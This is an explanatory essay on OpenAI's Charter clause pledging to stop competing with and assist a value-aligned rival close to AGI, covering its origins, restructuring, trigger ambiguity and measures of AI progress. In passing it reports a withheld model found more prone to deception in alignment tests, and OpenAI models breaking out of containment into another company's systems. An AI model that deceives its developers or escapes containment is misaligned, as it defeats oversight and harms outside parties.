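# AI lab pledges to stop competing with and assist a rival close to AGI: what OpenAI's charter clause would require

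## What the clause says and where it came from

In April 2018, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was still a small nonprofit research laboratory. That month it published a short statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously gets close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Writers on the subject call this the stop-and-assist clause, or sometimes "merge and assist".

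The OpenAI Charter is closer to a mission statement with commitments in it than to a corporate charter in the legal sense. The document that legally constitutes a Delaware company and binds its directors is its certificate of incorporation, which is separate. The Charter was news at the time mainly for its ambition. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (10 April 2018) opened with the goal of building AGI.

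OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this economic standard without being conscious or resembling a human mind. The definition leaves open how much work counts as "most" and who would measure it. The clause depends on this definition because a rival's closeness to AGI would trigger the promise.

### The wording

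The clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety" and begins with OpenAI's fear that the last stretch of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The reasoning seems to be that when two laboratories are close to AGI, neither will spend a month on testing, even if both would like to, because the other might finish first. If one drops out and puts its people and computers behind the other, the remaining laboratory has time for the testing. OpenAI linked the fear to the promise with the word "therefore", which makes the promise a remedy for a late race, narrower than an offer to help whoever is ahead.

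The clause covers only a rival project that is both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI defined neither term. A value-aligned project presumably shares OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. If a careless laboratory pulls ahead, the clause does not require OpenAI to assist it or stop competing with it, although a race would be most dangerous in that case. The word "project" is broad enough to include a government programme or a university consortium as well as a company.

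The rival must also come "close to building AGI before we do", which is ambiguous. It could mean that the rival gets near AGI earlier than OpenAI does, or that the rival is close to finishing first, wherever OpenAI stands. Suppose OpenAI is already a year away from AGI when a rival draws level and looks likelier to finish first. OpenAI would have to stop competing with this rival and assist it only under the second reading. Under either reading, the promise takes effect before anyone has AGI. This fits the worry behind the clause, because help that came after AGI was built would add no time for safety.

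OpenAI then has two duties, to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A laboratory could fulfil one without the other, by abandoning its own AGI work but giving the rival nothing, or by sharing its research with the rival while still selling competing products. OpenAI promised both, using the verb "commit", which is firmer than the "strive" and "attempt" used elsewhere in the Charter.

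The clause leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so it contains no timetable and no list of what OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI made the promise alone but could hardly carry it out without the rival's consent, and it specified no fallback if the rival declines the help or talks break down.

The clause ends with an example of a trigger, the conditions that would bring the promise into effect: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This means the rival has a more than 50 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI says only that a "typical" condition "might be" this one, and a particular agreement could set the bar higher or lower. The example is easy to mistake for the rule, as it is the most concrete part of the clause.

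OpenAI can promise this without giving up its mission because it defined the mission as an outcome that another developer could bring about with its help. If the mission were to build AGI itself, keeping the promise would mean failing. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI, but would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to bring about AGI that is safe and beneficial. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, made the same point when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company's restructuring.

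The charter's "Technical leadership" principle pulls against this clause. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough by themselves. OpenAI could follow both principles by trying to lead until a rival that meets the clause's conditions gets close to AGI first, then stopping and using what it has learned to help. That would be hard in practice, because OpenAI has to try to lead every day and would have to stop perhaps once, after years of hiring people and raising money on the basis of being first.

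### Who wrote it

The Charter names no author. OpenAI described it in 2018 as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. According to later reporting, Dario Amodei played a large part in producing it. He was then a senior researcher at OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The fullest claim about the clause's origin is in "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a New Yorker article on OpenAI's chief executive by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026. The reporters had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took during his years at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary of the article, the notes show Amodei pressing for a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter, under which OpenAI would give its resources to a rival that was nearer to building AGI safely.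 The clause was also his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment, and as the deal closed he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss how the article was put together in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a Lawfare podcast.)

In 2019, Amodei probably wanted to protect the clause from a new investor's terms. He cannot have been demanding that OpenAI write it, because OpenAI had already published it in April 2018.

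A Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, describes the months before the Charter. In the autumn of 2017, an adviser hired by Amodei told OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate AI companies, and eventually mediate between them and the US government. The goal was something like an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman took from the presentation the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When he named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council as the buyers, Amodei considered quitting. Elon Musk, until then OpenAI's main funder, left early in 2018, and the Charter came out soon afterwards. A promise to stand aside for a good rival clearly resembles the coordination idea, though Hagey and Jin do not connect the two. They also report that Amodei, who had contributed more to the Charter than Brockman, was annoyed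 when Brockman went on a podcast to talk about it.

Most of this evidence traces back to Amodei's own notes or grievances, and he and OpenAI's other leaders parted on bad terms. It seems likely that he pushed for the clause, but the reporting does not establish that it was his alone. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic, which he now runs and which is one of the companies that might one day ask OpenAI to honour the clause.

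Like Amodei, OpenAI has spoken of a merger. When it announced its new for-profit arm in March 2019, it cited the Charter and said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors", to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. This paraphrases the clause loosely. "Willing" is weaker than "commit", though a merger is more drastic than most forms of assistance. The paraphrase also drops the requirement that the rival be safety-conscious and doesn't specify how close to AGI it must be. The Charter doesn't mention money, but OpenAI evidently understood, when it first sought investors on a commercial footing, that keeping this promise could cost them their returns.

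For a while, OpenAI took the Charter seriously. The Next Web (2020), summarising Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review, reported that Brockman recited it "like scripture" and that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it. By 2026, according to Tech Brew's summary, insiders were telling the New Yorker that the Charter no longer guided the company's behaviour.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

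OpenAI has changed its form twice since making the promise. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In March 2019, according to its timeline, it announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and holds a large stake in it.

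That last change came only after months of public pressure and scrutiny by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who forced OpenAI away from an earlier proposal. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, presents the result as a partial victory for the original mission. It lists the survival of the "stop and assist" commitment among the gains and calls it binding, though whether it is legally binding is less certain. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, is more pessimistic. It accepts that the Foundation controls the PBC but points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. Nearly all the people who would decide whether to stand aside for a rival therefore now have shareholders to consider, which was not the case in 2018.

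### Omitted from the new principles, kept in the Charter

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second statement of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it does not include the stop-and-assist clause or mention the Charter. Desmarais treated the new text as an update of the 2018 one in a Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, and wrote in a subheading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had deleted the clause.

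Publishing the new principles did not remove the Charter, which is a separate page on OpenAI's website. AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, dates from 8 April 2026, shortly before the new principles. A stored copy of OpenAI's own page from 16 August, sixteen weeks after the principles, has the clause in identical words. No later copy shows whether the page still has the clause in December 2026. The attorneys general had also required OpenAI to publish the Charter, so taking it down would be more than a routine website change.

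Desmarais still had a point. OpenAI now has two documents presented as its guiding principles, and it has begun to cite the newer one. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, meaning Altman's five. In April, Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he didn't mention the clause. OpenAI may still regard the clause as a commitment and have seen no need to repeat it, or it may have quietly stopped relying on it; the published texts are compatible with either explanation.

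The closest thing to the clause in the new principles is a sentence under "resilience". Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts", so that serious alignment, safety or societal problems are under control "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause because it covers any AGI effort, whatever its values or chances of success. It is otherwise milder, because it is an expectation rather than a commitment and the collaboration is temporary. OpenAI would pause, work with others on the problem, and then resume building, whereas the clause would require it to stop competing.

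OpenAI's leaders have also come to speak differently about competition. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026, says that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This does not directly contradict the 2018 worry, since competition could be healthy for most of the way to AGI and dangerous near the end, and the same essay proposes shared safety standards. But it shows a difficulty that was in the Charter from the beginning. OpenAI also promised there to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", yet if the leading laboratories merged their efforts to end the race, a single project would control the technology. Altman seems to feel strongly about this. Desmarais reports that in an April blog post he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that the only solution was to share the technology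 broadly so that nobody has the ring. That position is hard to reconcile with a promise to assist a single frontrunner.

### Pledges by other developers

The clause appears unusual among AI developers, although this impression is not based on a survey of every company's commitments. Anthropic is a natural place to look for a counterpart because its founders came from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) groups the company's work under five pillars, none of which is a promise to yield to another laboratory. One pillar is that safe development becomes universal practice, backed by law. Another is that democracies hold the lead in AI, which leaves open which company should be ahead.

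The closest parallel between laboratories dates from September 2026, when Amodei called for AI development to slow down and Altman backed him. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. Matching a commitment differs from the Charter's promise because both companies accept the same restraint and keep competing, so neither has to decide that the other deserves to win.

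## When a rival counts as close to building AGI

OpenAI's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI named nobody to estimate that chance. OpenAI, the rival and an outside forecaster could each get a different number from the same evidence. "Success" is also unclear, since it could mean that the rival builds AGI at all or that it builds AGI first. The promise concerns a rival that gets close "before we do", yet the example leaves out OpenAI's own position, so someone could apply it without checking whether the rival is ahead.

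### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The model assumes that each lab has a steady chance of building AGI over time. If a lab's yearly rate is λ, its chance of building AGI within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The rival has a rate of 0.4 and OpenAI has a rate of 0.5, so their average waits are two and a half years and two years.

The rival's chance of building AGI within two years is then 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 per cent, which is better than even and so meets the example trigger. OpenAI's own chance is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent. If the two arrival times are independent, the rival's chance of getting there first is its share of the combined rate, 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent, so OpenAI would have to stop competing with a lab that it would probably beat.

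If the rival has made the same pledge and each lab judges that the other has a better-than-even chance, both have to stop, and each must then help a project that has just shut down. Requiring the rival to be more likely to finish first would prevent this, because only one lab can meet that condition. The two-year test would then not be enough by itself to trigger the pledge.

A stricter reading counts only the chance that the rival builds AGI within two years and before OpenAI does. At these rates, that chance is 0.44 × (1 − e^(−1.8)), or about 37 per cent, so the trigger is not met. The table keeps OpenAI's rate at 0.5 and varies the rival's.

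| Rival's yearly rate | Rival builds AGI within two years | Rival is first, whenever that happens | Rival is first, and within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 29% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.35 | just over 50% | 41% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 58% | 53% |

On the literal reading, the trigger is met at a rate of about 0.35. On the strictest reading, it is met at about 0.63, when the rival's own chance of building AGI within two years is already 72 per cent. Near either threshold, a tiny difference in the rate determines whether the trigger is met. For example, rates of 0.33 and 0.36 give two-year chances of 48 and 51 per cent, and their median arrival dates are only two months apart. No evidence about AI progress is good enough to distinguish between those two rates.

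The literal test can also fail in the other direction. If the rival's rate is 0.3 and OpenAI's is 0.1, the rival will finish first three times out of four. But its chance of finishing within two years is only 45 per cent, so OpenAI could keep competing even though it is far behind.

The model is crude, because real arrival rates would presumably rise as labs got closer, and a breakthrough at one lab would often help the other. It still gives a useful conversion, since a better-than-even chance within two years is the same as a median arrival date less than two years away. Forecasters usually publish medians, so their forecasts are easy to compare with the Charter's example.

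### Possible measures of closeness

Nobody can observe an arrival rate, so whoever applied the clause would have to infer it from something measurable and relevant to the Charter's economic definition of AGI.

Public rankings of models are the easiest evidence to get. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took first place with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The software vendor Improvado reported that the two models tied on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Even which lab is ahead therefore depends on the index, and all these rankings leave out unreleased models.

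Even an agreed ranking would not show how far ahead the leader is or how close it is to AGI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, where each degree represents the same increase in heat. Epoch's two-point gap could represent a week's work or a year's, and there is no agreed score at which AGI begins.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI traced scores on MMLU, an exam-style test, from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 per cent. Latent Space reported that Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize team,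 which runs the reasoning test, cautioned against inferring from such scores that AGI has arrived, according to the software vendor MindStudio.

Testing models on real work comes closer to the Charter's definition of AGI. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that all six, including the two at the top of the ECI, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is a small and unusual sample of the economy, since Epoch's research may well be harder than most jobs and is all done at a desk. Still, it is direct evidence that a model can lead the rankings without being able to do a particular organisation's work.

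METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in time, which at least has meaning outside the test. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

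It is hard to infer from a model's time horizon how close it is to AGI. The original tasks were mostly software engineering, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to treating the curve as a forecast of when AI will replace knowledge workers in general. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress stayed exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. Newsroom America reported that when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. Much economically valuable work also requires judgment and has no automatic check of its quality.

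Forecasters who rely on the horizon have the same problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Coding is only one of the many occupations that the Charter's definition covers.

#### How much AI research AI does

A lab whose models can do AI research might reach AGI quickly, so the share of research that AI performs could be an early warning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

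That ratio is easy to over-read because it measures only how long agents run, not what they achieve. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

In a small trial reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and asked them all to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial provides a cleaner comparison than hours of agent use, but it covered one well-defined task and had no group working without AI.

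The broadest estimate concerns Anthropic, the rival most relevant to the clause. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause was uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. To decide whether Anthropic was close to AGI, a judge would also need to know how far it still had to go.

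Outsiders can't check the estimate either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. This is a serious problem for the clause, because OpenAI is one of those developers. The more convincing the evidence that a rival is close, the more reason the rival has to keep it from OpenAI, at least until OpenAI has agreed to stop competing.

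Anthropic has since offered to publish more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how labs divide their computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Leading labs would be easier to compare if they all reported the same figures, but somebody would still have to decide what share of research must be automated for a lab to count as two years from AGI.

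#### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use a language model's loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they would go before safety work caught up. A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. This measure does not depend on any particular set of tasks. Pachocki was not writing about the stop-and-assist clause, which lacks a measure like this for comparing labs.

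OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Someone extending the second line would conclude that OpenAI was close to AGI much sooner than someone extending the first would.

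The jump might be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated improvements at once. If so, the steep line reflects catching up and is a poor guide to 2027. Two indices of general capability showed no matching break in trend, and METR researchers have suggested that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the explanation, measures that should track the same progress give conflicting results on whether it has sped up.

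Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December, calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. His examples are OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would look closer to AGI if ranked by loss, but its capability score is also lower, at 137 against 149, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*.

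He also warned that labs could worsen their loss figures without weakening their models, and that a limit on loss would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. The clause could create the opposite incentive, because a rival that wanted OpenAI's people and computers would have a reason to look closer to AGI than it was.

The most serious problem with using loss to compare two labs is that each lab measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set. They are probably right, but that would only show which lab has the better pretrained model. Nobody knows what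 loss corresponds to AGI, and capability can keep rising while loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier.

### When AGI will arrive, or whether it has

There is no accepted measure of how close a lab is to AGI, so people rely on what the labs' leaders say. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Such a prediction is compatible with the charter's example trigger but does not meet it.

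During the week of Astra's release in September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Brockman closed the launch briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to techtrenches.dev, he also described AGI at the event as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition. Pachocki described Astra more modestly, as the automated research intern he had wanted. Three days later OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for a full automated AI researcher.

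Brockman could use the term "AGI" loosely because less now depends on it. Under OpenAI's older deal with Microsoft, certain payments would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI, and the two companies had agreed to let an expert panel judge whether it had. In April 2026, they stopped tying the payments to AGI. Willison (2026) traced the history of the arrangement, which went back to 2019.

The Charter still depends on the term "AGI", though. If OpenAI really had AGI in September 2026, no rival could come close to building it "before we do", and the clause could no longer apply. Epoch tested later models on its own work, and the results are a reason to doubt that OpenAI had met the Charter's definition. If it hadn't, the clause could still apply, and Brockman's remark suggests he thought AGI was very near.

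Independent forecasts are more useful than slogans because they define the event. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly updates its forecasts. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading lab would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the team said its timelines had become only slightly shorter. If the Charter's two-year test had concerned automated coders, Kokotajlo would have judged it met by then, while Lifland's median was still about two years too late.

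Within days of METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now expect an AI researcher better than the best humans to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

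White-collar automation is a fair stand-in for the Charter's AGI, though it leaves out physical work. The team's probability estimates range from well below a half to well above it. If the Charter's deadline had been the end of 2027, team members would have disagreed about whether the threshold had been reached, even though they shared their evidence and much of their modelling.

If the rate stays constant, the lowest forecast, 35 per cent in just under 14 months, becomes about 53 per cent over two years, and the highest becomes about 84 per cent. These are the chances that anyone builds such a system. If one particular rival has an even chance of being the first to build it, that rival's chance of doing so within two years is only 26 per cent on the lowest forecast and 42 per cent on the highest. All the team's forecasts would therefore meet the trigger if it covered anyone building such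 a system, but not if it covered only that rival getting there first.

Forecasts of 35 per cent and 65 per cent are not far apart by the standards of this field. Both mean that AGI may well come soon, and a sensible person would prepare for it under either. But with a threshold at 50 per cent, OpenAI owes the rival nothing at 49 per cent and everything the clause promises at 51 per cent. Forecasts are also likely to stay near 50 per cent for a long time as AGI approaches, and a single new report can move them across the threshold. With so much at stake, OpenAI could nearly always find a reputable forecaster on the side it preferred.

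### The argument that the trigger was already met

In March 2026 a blogger at mlumiste.com argued that the condition had been satisfied, in a post that daily.dev lists as *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*. The blogger cited Altman's predicted timelines for AGI, which had shortened to roughly two years, and public leaderboards, which showed OpenAI's flagship GPT models trailing those of Anthropic and Google. The blogger concluded that at least one rival presumably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and that OpenAI should therefore stop competing and help.

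The blogger addresses the question of whose forecast counts by using OpenAI's own, so Altman can't easily object that the timeline is too aggressive. The blogger also tries to show that the rivals were ahead, a comparison that the example trigger leaves out. The wider aim was to show the gap between OpenAI's founding ideals and its commercial incentives, and the argument does this well.

It is weaker as an application of the clause. "Roughly two years" is too vague for a test whose result can change with a difference of a few months. If Altman meant it as a median, the chance of AGI within two years is exactly even, and the trigger requires better than even. He might also have been describing a target or an optimistic case. A forecast that someone will build AGI in two years also does not mean that any one rival has a better-than-even chance, as the AI Futures Project's numbers show.

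The rankings are the more serious weakness. A chatbot leaderboard measures how well released models answer today's users or perform on today's tests. It does not measure the research, computing power or unreleased models that would determine who builds AGI, and a lab can move up the rankings by making its product more pleasant to use. Altman seems to have treated ranking first and building AGI as separate goals. He reportedly set AGI work aside for a time so that OpenAI could be "at the top of things like LM arena", a popular chatbot ranking, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*.

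Six months later, OpenAI led Epoch's index. Had it followed the blogger's advice in March, it would have given up its own AGI work to help a lab that it was about to overtake in at least one major ranking. A lead that can be lost in half a year is a poor basis for a decision that OpenAI could not easily reverse. The change in ranking doesn't prove the rivals were further from AGI in March, though, since September's index is no better a guide to AGI than the spring's leaderboards were.

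## Who would judge the rival, and by what standard

OpenAI named no judge in the clause and set no standard of proof. Someone would have to find that a rival was close to AGI, value-aligned and safety-conscious. A judge who was 80 per cent sure of each condition, and treated them as independent, would be only about 51 per cent sure that all three held. At 75 per cent each, that falls to about 42 per cent. A judge who wanted OpenAI to keep competing could therefore rely on a little doubt about each condition, without calling the rival reckless.

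### Candidates inside OpenAI

Management would probably face the question first. Altman, Brockman and their colleagues decide what OpenAI trains and sells, and they could open talks with a rival at any time. They have also shown they will hold back a product. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it.

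That objection applies more strongly to the clause. OpenAI withheld one model and later released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, but managers who declared that a rival qualified would be giving up the work they came to OpenAI to do. Some of them could also lose money on outside investments. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Altman and Brockman both hold equity in Cerebras, a chip maker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract, and OpenAI would presumably buy fewer chips if it stopped competing. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that management has also moved the seven employees of a team that promoted the company's mission to other work.

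The PBC's board oversees management and could approve or refuse a deal with a rival. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but Not For Private Gain (2026) considers a majority of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business, through companies they run or holdings in the sector. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These ties seem weaker than Altman's, since a customer could buy AI from the remaining labs. But the PBC's directors also have duties to its shareholders, who would lose a great deal if OpenAI stood aside.

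The Foundation's board can put more pressure on the PBC than its charitable role suggests. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the board can appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or enter a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that normally covers mergers. The Foundation's directors could not negotiate a deal for the PBC, but they could replace PBC directors who refused to negotiate one.

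In practice, the Foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves, because most of them also sit on the PBC board. The only two who don't are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the restructuring agreements for a second director who serves only the Foundation. He attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The other nine could have to weigh shareholders' interests in one meeting and set them aside in the next.

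The Foundation also has its own financial interest. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in the PBC at close to $200 billion. If OpenAI stopped competing, much of that value could disappear, along with the grants it would have paid for. Even a director who cared only about the mission might count those grants as a reason to keep competing.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, looks like the most natural judge because its whole job is safety. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require precautions "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General also obtained a promise of a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

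The committee could bring about something like the first half of the clause, in which OpenAI stops competing, by refusing to approve releases. It has no evident power to make OpenAI assist the rival, as the second half requires, because it cannot order the PBC to send a rival its researchers or computers.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases many other times, and that there had been no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript. This is evidence that the committee has real influence. But the two formal requests concerned OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made them. A company can accept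 a delay far more easily than a decision to leave the race, so the lack of pushback is weak evidence of how management would react to the clause.

The committee's limited capacity is another problem. Its members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the PBC. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. If the committee struggles to follow events inside OpenAI, it would find it very hard to assess another company.

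### What a judge could see

None of these bodies has a right to a rival's internal information. Kolter receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. If management never briefs the PBC's board on a rival's progress, he won't learn about it through these rights. Christiano probably knows more than the other directors about how rival models compare, because he has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He keeps his government post but has withdrawn from all model evaluations there, so his knowledge will go out of date, and he presumably could not share confidential results.

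OpenAI's safety researchers may have the best view of how careful a rival is, through their ordinary contact with colleagues at other labs. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and two other internal bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outsiders. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, which required talking to people elsewhere. The letter gives only the researchers' side of a disputed dismissal. Still, if safety staff stop talking to other labs, OpenAI will know less about whether a rival is safety-conscious.

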